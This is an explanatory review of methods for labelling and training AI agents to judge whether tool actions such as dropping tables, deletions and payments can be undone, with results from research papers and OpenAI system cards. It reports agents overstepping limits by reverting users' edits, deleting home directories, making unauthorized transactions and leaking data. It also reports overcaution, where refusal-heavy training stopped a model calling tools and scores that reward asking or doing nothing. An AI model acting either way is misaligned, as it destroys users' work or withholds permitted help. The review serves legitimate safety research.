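Models are sometimes more cautious than people when labelling tools for risk, and sometimes less. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two models judged whether tools were destructive, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 89% of tools. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 tools. They were sure about 56, and their answer matched the models' on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had called a tool destructive when the people judged its action reversible or harmless.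 In Li and colleagues' check, the person was more cautious than the model, mainly about vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data. A team that relies on model labels may therefore get too many warnings about deletions and too few about privacy.

A rater who works from a tool's description also picks up any mistakes in it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose code doesn't match their description, and urges developers to disclose any changes a tool makes and to update the description whenever the code changes.

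A simulator avoids rater disagreement by computing the label from the state. The training environment PERMANENCE, for example, sets an action's class by checking which copies of the data remain. Its labels are consistent, but they account only for what the designer built in. If the simulated company has no tax report that needs the deleted data, the simulator will label the deletion harmless, though an accountant would not.

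Some researchers combine the two methods. In *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 invents a task and writes criteria for it, such as a tool that the agent must call, and ordinary programs check nearly all of the criteria. The checks are exact, but they can't correct for a badly chosen criterion.

### Rules with examples at the boundary

A short definition leaves each rater to decide the borderline cases. The fast checking models that Beno tested did better once Claude Opus 5.5 had added examples of what does and doesn't count to the one-sentence rules. Under the rule for permanent deletion, removing a build folder counts even if a program could regenerate it, as does dropping a table through any database tool or emptying the trash. Moving a file to the trash doesn't count, nor does a dry run or a note that contains the text of a deletion command.

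All 23 models caught more hazards with the examples than with the definitions alone, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 22 of them also interrupted fewer harmless actions. Most of the improvement carried over to 16 new scenarios. Beno then replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models changed by half a point or less, while six weaker ones lost 2 to 10 points. The examples apparently helped the strong models by showing where the rule's boundary lies, not by explaining what the commands do.

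GPT-6 wrote and labelled the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them under a written rulebook without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels. Only about 6% of the labels in the test set mark a hazard, so even careless raters would agree on most of them, but the models also agreed on every rule in 96.6% of cases. Before the tests, people reviewed only the development cases.

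Beno acknowledges that a model without the examples may sometimes have lost points for a reasonable but narrower reading of a rule. Part of the improvement therefore comes from models learning the rulebook's conventions. A company that writes its own rules wants models to learn them, but this part of the improvement doesn't show that the models became better judges of risk.

Beno's labels depend only on the call, not on whether a backup exists. Under GPT-6's version of the deletion rule, the checker ignores earlier backups, so dropping `customers_old` counts as a permanent deletion even if a snapshot exists. This suits a checker that sees only the command, but an agent trained only on these labels would have no reason to look for the snapshot.

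### What raters disagree about

Three disputes explain many of the differences between labels.

Labellers must decide whether a call's risk class should account for possible failures. Waghmare and Sufi label each call as though it succeeds exactly as requested, because any tool can malfunction, and counting every possible failure would push most changes into R4. But some failures are foreseeable and also make the undo unreliable. For example, a refund makes up for a mistaken payment only if the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov point out that if no confirmation arrives, an agent that refunds anyway may give away money for a payment that never happened. It seems better to base the class on the successful case and to note under the recovery route whether the agent can find out what happened.

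Actions that send notifications are harder to label. For example, an agent might move a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar emails all the guests, and the agent then moves the meeting back. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as R4 if its purpose is to deliver something to outsiders. If the notification is incidental, they ignore it and class the underlying change, so moving the meeting could be R1. But R1 also requires that no outsider has seen the changed state, and a rater who applies that condition literally will choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

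When an action sends a notice, raters could ask what the notice reveals and to whom, since a second email can correct a meeting time but can't undo a disclosure. Counting every notice would make almost any change in a shared workspace irreversible, while ignoring them all would treat a calendar change that tells 500 customers about a secret product launch as restorable. Trofimov and Novikov add that outsiders may act before the correction arrives. For example, a supplier may start work on an offer that the agent then withdraws, and the withdrawal doesn't undo that work.

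The last dispute is whether reversibility and severity belong on one scale. Li and colleagues combine them, along with data sensitivity, which suits software that needs a single threshold. But by the wording of their scale, a tool that permanently deletes scratch files is L4 because the action is irreversible, while one that opens patients' medical records may be only L3. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately keep severity out of their classes, but it still affects some labels because R3 includes every change to access or availability. Removing a colleague's access is R3 even if the agent could restore it with one command.

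Trofimov and Novikov list five separate properties of an action, including whether it is safe to repeat, whether it can be undone, and whether it can be reordered with others. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the order matters if another command has to read the record first. Adding 5 to a total can happen before or after other additions, but doing it twice gives the wrong answer.

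Each extra field takes raters more time, so it should change some decision. The MCP maintainers apply a similar test to proposed hints, asking what a client would do differently. Reversibility and severity both pass. If an action is hard to undo, the agent can often make it easier to undo by saving a copy first. If a mistake would be severe even with a copy, as when dropping a table stops a shop from taking orders, the agent still has reason to ask first. A developer can combine the two labels into one number later, but can't recover them from that number.

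## How are agents trained to see that the state changes the risk?

Even with labels that take the state into account, a model can learn to react to the command alone if every deletion in its training data is dangerous. Researchers studied this problem in robots and puzzle games before language-model agents existed.

### Reading reversibility from the order of events

If a glass falls off a table and shatters, every recording shows it on the table first and on the floor afterwards. A rubber ball bounces, so recordings show it going down and coming back up. Given two shuffled moments from a recording, a program can tell which came first for the glass but can only guess for the ball. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) uses this example to explain the method published in *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021).

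One method records an agent's behaviour, picks pairs of events that happened close together, shuffles each pair and trains a neural network to predict which event came first. The timestamps give the correct order, so nobody has to label the data. If the network predicts the order with very high confidence, the method treats the step between the two events as irreversible.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) writes the underlying quantity, called precedence, as a ratio. For an action that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, it is

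$$\psi(s', s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{pairs in which } s' \text{ comes after } s]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{pairs of } s \text{ and } s' \text{ in either order}]}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that the action is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 suggests that it isn't.

Grinsztajn and colleagues used the network's predictions in two ways. In one, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent took a step that looked irreversible. In the other, they used a filter that rejected such steps and made the agent choose again. They tested the penalty on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but about half the levels require at least one. The agent with the penalty got stuck less often and solved virtually all the levels, so it still made irreversible moves when it needed to. In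 Cartpole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent that chose moves at random but had the filter reached the maximum score of 50,000, while standard learning agents typically scored below 3,000.

Companies keep timestamped logs of what their agents do, so they could apply the same method to tool actions. But precedence measures what happened in the logs, which may differ from what was possible. If a company has good snapshots but has never needed to restore a dropped table, its logs always show the table existing first and missing later. Dropping a table then scores 1, as if no snapshot existed. The logs of a test system that rebuilds its tables every night would show both orders, so the same command would look harmless.

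The network also can't distinguish states that look the same in the logs. For example, two databases might have logs that list the tables but not the backups. In one, someone drops a table and restores it from a snapshot. In the other, someone drops a table that has no snapshot. Across both logs, the table's absence follows its presence twice and precedes it once, so dropping the table scores 2/3 in both databases. The right scores would be about 0.5 with the snapshot and 1 without it. The error is worse for disclosure, because a log in which an agent sends an email and then deletes it from the sent folder makes the sending look reversible.

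### Searching for the point of no return

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used labels from people but needed far fewer than earlier methods. They worked with simulated robots that can get stuck. For example, a robot arm learning to insert a peg may knock it off the table and then can do nothing useful until somebody puts it back.

In the PAINT system, a person labels a recording by finding the boundary between reversible and irreversible states. This is enough because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, and every state before a reversible one is also reversible. The person looks at the middle of the recording, decides whether the robot could still have recovered, and repeats with whichever half contains the boundary. A recording of length $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ answers, or about ten for 1,000 steps.

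In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't climb out of, PAINT used an average of 3,260 answers to label all 200,000 visited states as reversible or irreversible. A classifier trained on these labels taught the agent to avoid irreversible states and to ask for help when it seemed to be stuck. PAINT needed 80 resets while learning to place a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, significantly fewer than an agent that used precedence. In the maze, the classifier wrongly marked recoverable areas away from the route as irreversible. This did no harm there, but similar mistakes would make an office agent ask needless questions.

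A reviewer could use the same search on a language-model agent's log. If a session of 60 tool calls ends with a lost table, the reviewer can find the call that lost it by checking at six points whether the agent could still have restored the table. But the two properties can fail on a system that other people use. At call 50, an administrator might give the agent's account permission to restore snapshots, so the agent can now recover a table that it could not recover at call 40. A snapshot might expire between two calls, and the search would then point to a moment when the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent loses a second table later in the session, the search finds only the first loss.

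Robots can also learn by getting stuck dozens of times, because a person can always put the peg back, but an agent can't learn about production databases that way. However, a language model has read a great deal about backups before its first practice task, so it mostly needs training to base its decision on the backup it finds.

### One changed fact

A contrastive state pair is two cases with the same request and proposed action, but one fact differs, which changes the right decision. Here is one for the customer table.

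| | Safe twin | Unsafe twin |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Remove the old customer table" | The same |
| Proposed action | `DROP TABLE customers_old` on the live database | The same |
| Other facts | The table has 48,000 rows, nothing reads it, and the agent's account can restore snapshots | The same |
| Tables in last night's snapshot | `customers`, `customers_old`, `orders` | `customers`, `orders` |
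| Right decision | Drop the table and tell the user about the snapshot | Save a copy first, or ask |

An agent that always drops the table gets one twin right, and so does an agent that always asks. If the grader gives credit only when both decisions are right, both agents score zero. An agent that tossed a coin for each decision would succeed on a quarter of pairs, and to do better it would have to look at the snapshot.

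The designer has to update everything the change affects. For instance, a snapshot without the 48,000 rows should be a smaller file, or an agent that compares file sizes will find contradictory evidence. File size is a real cue, though a weaker one than the list of tables.

Differences the designer didn't intend are more of a problem. Suppose someone writes the requests for the unsafe twins separately and often adds "I think we're done with it". If the phrase appears in 80% of the unsafe twins and 10% of the safe ones, an agent that asks whenever it sees the phrase will be right 85% of the time without checking anything. Training will reward that shortcut, which is useless once real users write the requests. A designer can test for such leaks by training a simple classifier on the requests alone, which can't do better than 50% if the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Backup file names, log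 length and table order can leak the answer too.

Lu and colleagues' StateAlign method builds pairs on a large scale by having a language model remove one piece of information from a user's message. The model must also remove aliases and codes that could reveal the missing value, keep the tone and rough length, and make the message read as if the user had simply forgotten to mention the value. It can't use placeholders. A further check discards cases in which the value can still be inferred. However, if only one message in a pair has been rewritten, the model's style may itself become a cue, so it would be safer to rewrite both.

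The safe twin matters because a model trained only on reasons to hold back learns to hold back in general. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found this by accident while training small models to use office tools, as described in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They included public tool-use examples that contained many template refusals, and the model learned not to call tools. Its accuracy on part of a standard function-calling test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out the refusals restored it to 84.8%. The model had looked perfect on the researchers' own tests, so a team that tests only the cases it trained on could miss the same fault.

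Kovalenko and Redchych also compared training on good examples alone with training that additionally pushed the model away from bad actions. The additional training didn't help on tasks unlike the training ones, while good examples of a specific behaviour improved exactly that behaviour. For the customer table, this suggests giving the model an example of the right response to each twin: dropping the table in one, and saving a copy or asking in the other. Their own labels wouldn't produce such a pair, though, because they mark the tool as "destructive", so a deletion needs confirmation whether or not a backup exists.

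Researchers use similar counterfactual cases to test agents, as in *AgentBoundary* (2026) and *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026).

### StateAlign

Lu and colleagues start from recorded tool-use tasks and edit the conversation or the list of tools to create five kinds of state:

- The agent has everything it needs and should make the call.
- The user left out a value, so the agent should ask for it.
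- A value is missing but a tool can supply it, so the agent should look it up.
- No available tool can do the job, so the agent should decline.
- The task is already complete, so the agent should stop.

This produced about 30,000 training examples, 55% of which are linked to a counterpart from the same source that calls for a different action.

Each attempt at a task earns an outcome reward, which is zero if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, the reward is

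$$R_{\text{out}} = 0.8^{\,k-1} \times \alpha \times c,$$

where $k$ is the step at which the agent makes the requested call, $\alpha$ is 0.5 if it made extra calls and 1 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 only if it then continues or stops as it should. An agent that asks for a missing value and then makes the call scores 0.8.

The outcome reward gives one number for a whole attempt, but parts of the reasoning within an attempt can be better than others. Lu and colleagues therefore also score each token, meaning each word or piece of a word that the model writes. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, estimates how likely the token would be in the current state and in the paired state. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

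$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_0(y_t \mid h, z, p_t) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \tilde{h}, \tilde{z}, p_t),\ -1,\ 1\big).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $p_t$ is the text before it, $h$ is the current conversation and tools, and $\tilde{h}$ is their paired version. The reference paths $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are short outlines of the right steps in each state, and only the frozen copy receives them.

In one of their pairs, a user asks when somebody created an image. The user gives the image's ID in one state and leaves it out in the other. The model is in the state without the ID, and its reasoning reaches "the user didn't", followed by "mention". Later it speculates that the ID is already "known". With invented probabilities, the scores would be:

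| Token | Probability, ID missing | Probability, ID given | Difference in logs | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mention" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| "known" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Training makes "Mention" more likely because it fits the state in which the ID is missing, and "Known" less likely because it fits the other state. Clipping stops a single token from dominating. Without it, a token with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.0005 in the other would score 6.9.

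The token scores then join the outcome reward in a single objective:

$$J = J_{\text{out}} + \lambda J_{\text{pair}}, \qquad J_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h, p_t).$$

$J_{\text{out}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $Z$ is the number of tokens it wrote in the batch. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the two tokens have weights of 0.1 and −0.069 before division by $Z$.

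The token scores are most useful when all attempts at a task earn the same outcome reward. Lu and colleagues train with GRPO, which scores attempts relative to one another, so if all eight attempts at a task score 0.8, the outcome reward provides no training signal. They examined 50 groups of successful attempts with tied rewards, and the average token scores differed between attempts in every group.

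Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. The outcome reward alone, without the token scores, produced most of that gain, reaching 53.0%. The constructed states seem to have mattered more than the token scores. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, training on the constructed states gave 51.9%, compared with 47.2% for training on the original data.

The token scores had a clearer effect on hallucinated tools. One test gives the model no tools and measures how often it acts as if it had one.

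| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | With token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

Rewarding outcomes alone made all three models worse on this test, even though the training data included tasks that were impossible with the available tools. The full method improved on the untrained models, but Qwen3-8B still hallucinated in more than half the cases.

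Lu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on pairs not used in training, in which one state lacks a value and the other supplies it. The share of pairs where the model made both decisions correctly rose from 63.5% to 76.9% after training. LoopTool, a rival training method without the token scores, reached 75.4%, so the pairing gave only a small advantage here. Training also made the model more likely to follow its own reasoning. When that reasoning had decided to ask or do something else first, the untrained model still made the call in 17.4% of responses, compared with 4.5% after training.

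None of the five states concerns whether somebody can undo an action. To apply the method to the customer table, a designer would have to write a reference path for each twin, such as "list the snapshot's tables, find that `customers_old` is missing, save a copy, then drop the table". The frozen model's probabilities would also have to reflect that dropping a table missing from the snapshot is a permanent loss. If the model assigned the same words equal probability in both states, the token scores would all be close to zero and the agent would learn nothing from the pairing.

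### Computing the class from a simulated state

*PERMANENCE* directly trains a model to judge reversibility. Chanikya Nelapatla built three simulators for it: a file system, a Git repository and a database. Before each action, the model has to predict the action's reversibility class (R5 means permanent loss) and give its confidence. The reward depends on how the prediction compares with the class that the environment computes. Nelapatla's Hugging Face profile lists the environment and a trained model.

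An action's class changes with the simulated state. Changing a table's rows is R2 inside an open transaction and R3 or R4 after a commit, depending on the backups. A forced push is R4 if the overwritten commits survive on another machine and R5 if they survive nowhere. The environment also tracks which later options an action has ruled out. Its demonstration pairs a safe run with a matching unsafe run so that a viewer can find the step that caused the damage.

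Nelapatla trained a small, open Llama 3.2 model from Meta for 1,200 episodes on one modest graphics chip. The trained model classified all 24 valid held-out scenarios correctly, made no catastrophic misjudgments and scored 0.69 higher than a scripted baseline.

These figures are limited evidence about real systems. A model with a 10% error rate would get 24 out of 24 about 8% of the time. The scripted baseline is a weak comparison, because some of the gain over it may come from what Llama 3.2 already knew about databases. The held-out scenarios also run on the simulators that the model trained on, so a model could succeed by learning the rules of three small programs. In a company's systems, the agent would have to discover which copies exist. An agent could also correctly predict R5 and still drop the table.

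### Predicting what comes next

Some researchers train models to predict the results of actions, expecting that this will help the models choose better. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues et al., 2025) does this with a method called DyMo. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from two sets of examples. One pairs requests with the right tool calls, and the other, taken from old logs, also includes what happened when the software ran a call. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps practising these predictions while it learns to make better calls.

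In the DyMo experiments, a small model from Cohere predicted the benchmark's pass-or-fail message for each call. It was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common result. Training the model to predict results also made it better at using tools. When no available tool could satisfy a request, it correctly avoided a call in 76.3% of cases, compared with 58.1% without this training. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated that gap, but overall accuracy was still higher with DyMo in both training stages (83.6%) than without it (80.3%).

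The model can also use its predictions to choose an action. It drafts several calls, predicts the result of each and makes only the one most likely to pass. With 64 drafts, overall accuracy reached 90.7%, up from 85.8% with one. This method suits actions that an agent can't try repeatedly, such as payments.

But a command's immediate result often doesn't depend on whether anybody can undo it. PostgreSQL prints `DROP TABLE` after dropping a table in both the safe and the unsafe twin, and a pass-or-fail message is also the same in both. A model could therefore predict the result perfectly and learn nothing about snapshots. More recent methods learn from more of what the environment returns. They include ECHO, which Microsoft has added to an open standard for training environments, and the method in *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). These methods would also miss the difference between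 the twins unless the recording went on long enough for somebody to try a restore.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to predict the state that each proposed tool call will lead to and class that state as safe, critical or unsafe. The model runs on the server that offers the tools. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available action could cause a disaster. For example, a database's only snapshot may have just been deleted. SafeMCP blocks calls it predicts will lead to an unsafe state. In a critical state, it hides the dangerous tools so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

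Training has three stages. The model first learns to predict the next state and to list the unsafe steps that could follow. It then studies 2,000 worked examples, divided equally among the three classes. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing the right class and listing the right tools to hide. The researchers built some of the data by taking a harmless run and changing it at a key decision so that it went wrong. The original and changed runs are close to a contrastive pair.

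The researchers tested SafeMCP on ToolEmu, a benchmark of ambiguous tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. With GPT-4o as the agent, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99, while the task completion score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but task completion fell more, from 0.54 to 0.42. Both agents are now well out of date. The training data included tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, which the researchers also used as tests, so the scores probably overstate how well SafeMCP would work with unfamiliar tools.

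Learning to predict states seems to have helped only modestly. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the full system had a harm score of 0.19. Without the prediction stage the score was 0.26, and without reinforcement learning it was 0.36.

### Scoring the whole session

In RUBAS, Loye and colleagues score a complete session against a checklist, or rubric, written for that particular task. The items fall under four headings: which tools the agent used, what values it passed to them, whether its reply was safe, and whether it helped the user. Each heading $i$ gets a score $r_i$ from −1 to 1, equal to $2q - 1$ if the agent met a weighted share $q$ of the items. The reward is the weighted average of the headings:

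$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For the unsafe twin of the customer table, a designer might give tool use a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 1. The agent would earn one tool-use point for listing the snapshot's tables and two for leaving the customer table alone. It would earn the helpfulness point for telling the user that the snapshot lacks the table.

| What the agent does | Tool use | Helpfulness | Reward |
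|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the snapshot's tables, then explains the problem and asks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks at once without checking | 0.33 | −1 | 0 |
| Drops the table at once | −1 | −1 | −1 |

This distinguishes an informed question from a reflexive one, while a simple reward for not deleting would not. The safe twin needs a different rubric that gives credit for dropping the table.

Loye and colleagues trained on 2,353 tasks: 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 harmless. Across four safety benchmarks, the average risk score of Qwen3-8B fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, based on whether the agent refused or used only safe tools, reduced it to 24.2%. Accuracy on ordinary function calls fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The two methods differed much less on Qwen3-14B, where the risk score was 24.8% with theirs and 26.4% with the simpler reward.

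Removing each heading in turn showed its contribution. Dropping the check on replies lowered the safety score by 12 points. Dropping the check on the values passed to tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy on function calls by 3.8. A team that tracked only the safety score might decide to stop checking those values, even though they include the size of a payment.

In one example, a user asks an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained with other methods deleted files, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation. Asking was the right response to a vague request, but it doesn't show that the model considered the state, because there was no matching case in which the files had a backup and the user had named them. Also, much of the benchmark risk comes from malicious requests or planted instructions, and a model can learn to resist those without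 learning anything about backups.

### Labels, simulators and reference answers

| Method | Source of the right answer | What a team has to supply | Whether a missing snapshot changes the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Timestamps | Recordings | Only if people in the recordings restore tables |
| PAINT | A person's answers, about $\log_2 T$ per recording | Recordings and someone to reset the environment | Yes, if the person checks |
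| StateAlign | Reference paths for both states | Paired tasks with recorded tool results | Yes, if the twins differ in that fact |
| PERMANENCE | The simulator's record of surviving copies | Simulators | Yes |
| DyMo | Logged results of tool calls | Logs, and a test environment for reinforcement learning | Not through the immediate result |
| SafeMCP | Safety classes and lists of dangerous tools | Safe and unsafe versions of simulated runs | Yes, if the classes take it into account |
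| RUBAS | A checklist that a model writes for each task | Simulated tasks; Loye and colleagues used 82 environments with 805 tools | Only if the checklist mentions it |

Logs are the easiest training data to collect, but each one records what a command did in only one state, so someone has to construct the matching example with a different state. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer can delete one entry from the list of snapshots and the program recomputes the action's class, though only for the dangers built into it. StateAlign can start from realistic conversations, but each new kind of state needs its own editing rules, reference paths and checks for leaks.

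A team could also get labels by copying a real database along with its backup arrangements, dropping the table in the copy and trying to restore it. The case is a safe twin if the restore works and an unsafe one if it fails. The failure may have a cause that nobody would have put into a simulator, such as an expired password in the backup script. Kovalenko and Redchych already check their training examples by replaying the calls in a simulated office. Replaying them in copies of real systems would cost more, and it works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so it can't show whether a customer will forget an email.

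## What have AI developers trained into released models, and with what results?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The cards describe some of the training that teaches released models to handle destructive and high-stakes actions, and report the models' scores on the companies' own tests.

### Protecting edits the agent didn't make

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that simple-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve commands that delete or corrupt data, like `rm -rf` or a forced push. OpenAI had also noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working.

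Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in `billing.py`, then corrects a tax rate in the same file while the agent works. The fix fails, so the agent runs `git restore billing.py`, which discards both the failed fix and the new tax rate. If the user hadn't edited the file, the command would have done no harm. By default, Codex can't change files outside the project folder, but that limit doesn't protect `billing.py`, which is inside it.

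OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits during rollouts, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. An agent that did nothing would also earn this reward, so OpenAI presumably rewarded finishing the task as well, but it doesn't describe how it combined the two rewards.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 on a new test of whether models preserve the user's changes, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The gain over its predecessor is modest, and the simulated user may not account for all of it, because the models differ in other ways.

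OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. An agent that followed them would have asked about the tax rate before restoring the file.

Agents also have to clean up after themselves, so they can't always leave every edit alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. The right decision depends on who made each edit. For example, if only the agent has changed `billing.py`, it can restore the whole file, but if the user has changed it too, the agent has to undo its own lines and leave the rest. These two cases are close to a contrastive state pair, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it matched the tasks in pairs.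 On difficult long rollouts, GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at reverting only its own work.

A different test of GPT-5.5 was less encouraging. OpenAI had both models continue real coding tasks from inside the company and sorted the misbehaviour it found into types. GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely to act as though existing work were its own, the mistake the training was meant to prevent. It was also more likely to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were low severity.

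### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

GPT-5.6, from July 2026, is a family of three models: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions in the prompt not to overwrite things, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them.

OpenAI's test gives the model a difficult task in a project where testers have planted user changes and data that are easy to overwrite. One score is for leaving the planted material intact, and the other is for doing so and completing the task correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44, and Sol scored 0.83 and 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, then in each run the model either failed to preserve the material, preserved it but did not complete the task correctly, or succeeded at both.

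| Model | Overwrote planted material | Left it intact, task wrong | Left it intact, task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 41% | 32% |

The combined score matters because an agent can avoid all damage by doing nothing. An agent that read the task and stopped would score 1.00 for avoidance and 0 for avoidance with a correct result. If OpenAI published only the avoidance score, a model could improve on it just by attempting less.

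The combined score counts an overwritten file and a failed task as equally bad. GPT-5.5 and Sol tie on it, though Sol overwrote planted material about 40% more often. If a failed task costs the user $20 and lost work costs $200, the average cost per run would be about $33 with GPT-5.5 and $42 with Sol.

This comparison may understate Sol's performance. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the cautious prompts when it scored 0.88. If it did, Sol nearly matched that score without them. That would be useful to developers who build their own agents on Sol, since they may not think to write such a prompt.

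Avoidance scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, but changes in prompting also make it risky to read this as steady progress. OpenAI may have changed the test as well. For its harmful-content tests, it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because graders and data sets change.

The test also covers only data loss from conflicts with someone's edits. A model could score 1.00 and still delete users' home directories because of a redefined variable, as GPT-5.6 did in July.

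### Following a written confirmation policy

OpenAI trains its models to follow two kinds of confirmation policy when they operate software through its graphical interface. A platform-level policy covers high-risk actions, and a developer can add another for a particular product. The model receives the text of the policy in its instructions before the user's first message.

OpenAI could instead train a fixed list of actions into the model, but it would then have to retrain the model to change the list. With a written policy, it can edit the text when a new problem appears. Developers can also set different limits. A shop might let its agent refund up to $50 without asking, while a bank requires approval for every payment. The agent could then issue a $40 refund on its own at the shop but not at the bank, so the model has to use the policy to decide. Training this would require tasks that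 vary the policy while keeping the action the same, but OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks it used.

Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. The four earlier models that OpenAI lists, starting with GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in the first two categories and between 0.91 and 0.94 in the third. Scores for payments and messages have little room to improve, and the general score has barely changed across several releases.

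OpenAI doesn't define these scores. They seem to measure how often the model asks when the policy requires it. If so, an agent that asked before every click would score 1.00. In another test, OpenAI treats needless requests for permission as a fault, but that test measures whether a monitor can detect them from the model's reasoning, not how common they are.

### Workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI tested a wider range of harmful outcomes. The tests place the model in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks hard by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but every task can be completed safely. For example, a task might ask the agent to renew a subscription when the company has two accounts with nearly the same name.

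The table shows how often each model caused a harmful outcome, with and without a confirmation policy in its instructions. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
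| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths and eliminated its destructive actions. Without a policy, Astra was much more careful than Sol, so adding one changed little. A developer who forgets to write a policy therefore takes a much smaller risk with Astra than with Sol.

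The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. This may be because an instruction to ask before sharing sensitive data helps only if the model notices that it is about to share some.

Payments remained harder than deletions. Without a policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions 13 times as often as it took destructive actions. With a policy, neither model destroyed anything, but both still made unauthorized transactions, even though OpenAI gives purchases as an example of what the policy tells the model to ask about. Astra's advantage on payments also largely disappeared with the policy, as its rate of 4.3% was close to the 4.6% for Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation.

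OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between payments and deletions. One possible reason is that a deletion command often looks dangerous by itself, while a payment form looks the same whether or not the user has approved the purchase. An agent can also check whether anyone still uses a file, but it can't learn from its environment whether its user wanted to spend the money.

The payment tasks may also have been harder. Sol's rate for transactions is twice its overall rate, so the transaction figure must cover only some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each row covers or how difficult they were.

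Without those numbers, the zeros are also hard to interpret. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tries, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. Zero destructive actions in 100 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 tasks with up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI also doesn't report how many of these tasks each model finished. An agent that refused every task would score 0.0% in every row, so the table can't show whether Astra became safer by choosing better actions or by acting less. The combined score in the GPT-5.6 card was designed to distinguish these two cases.

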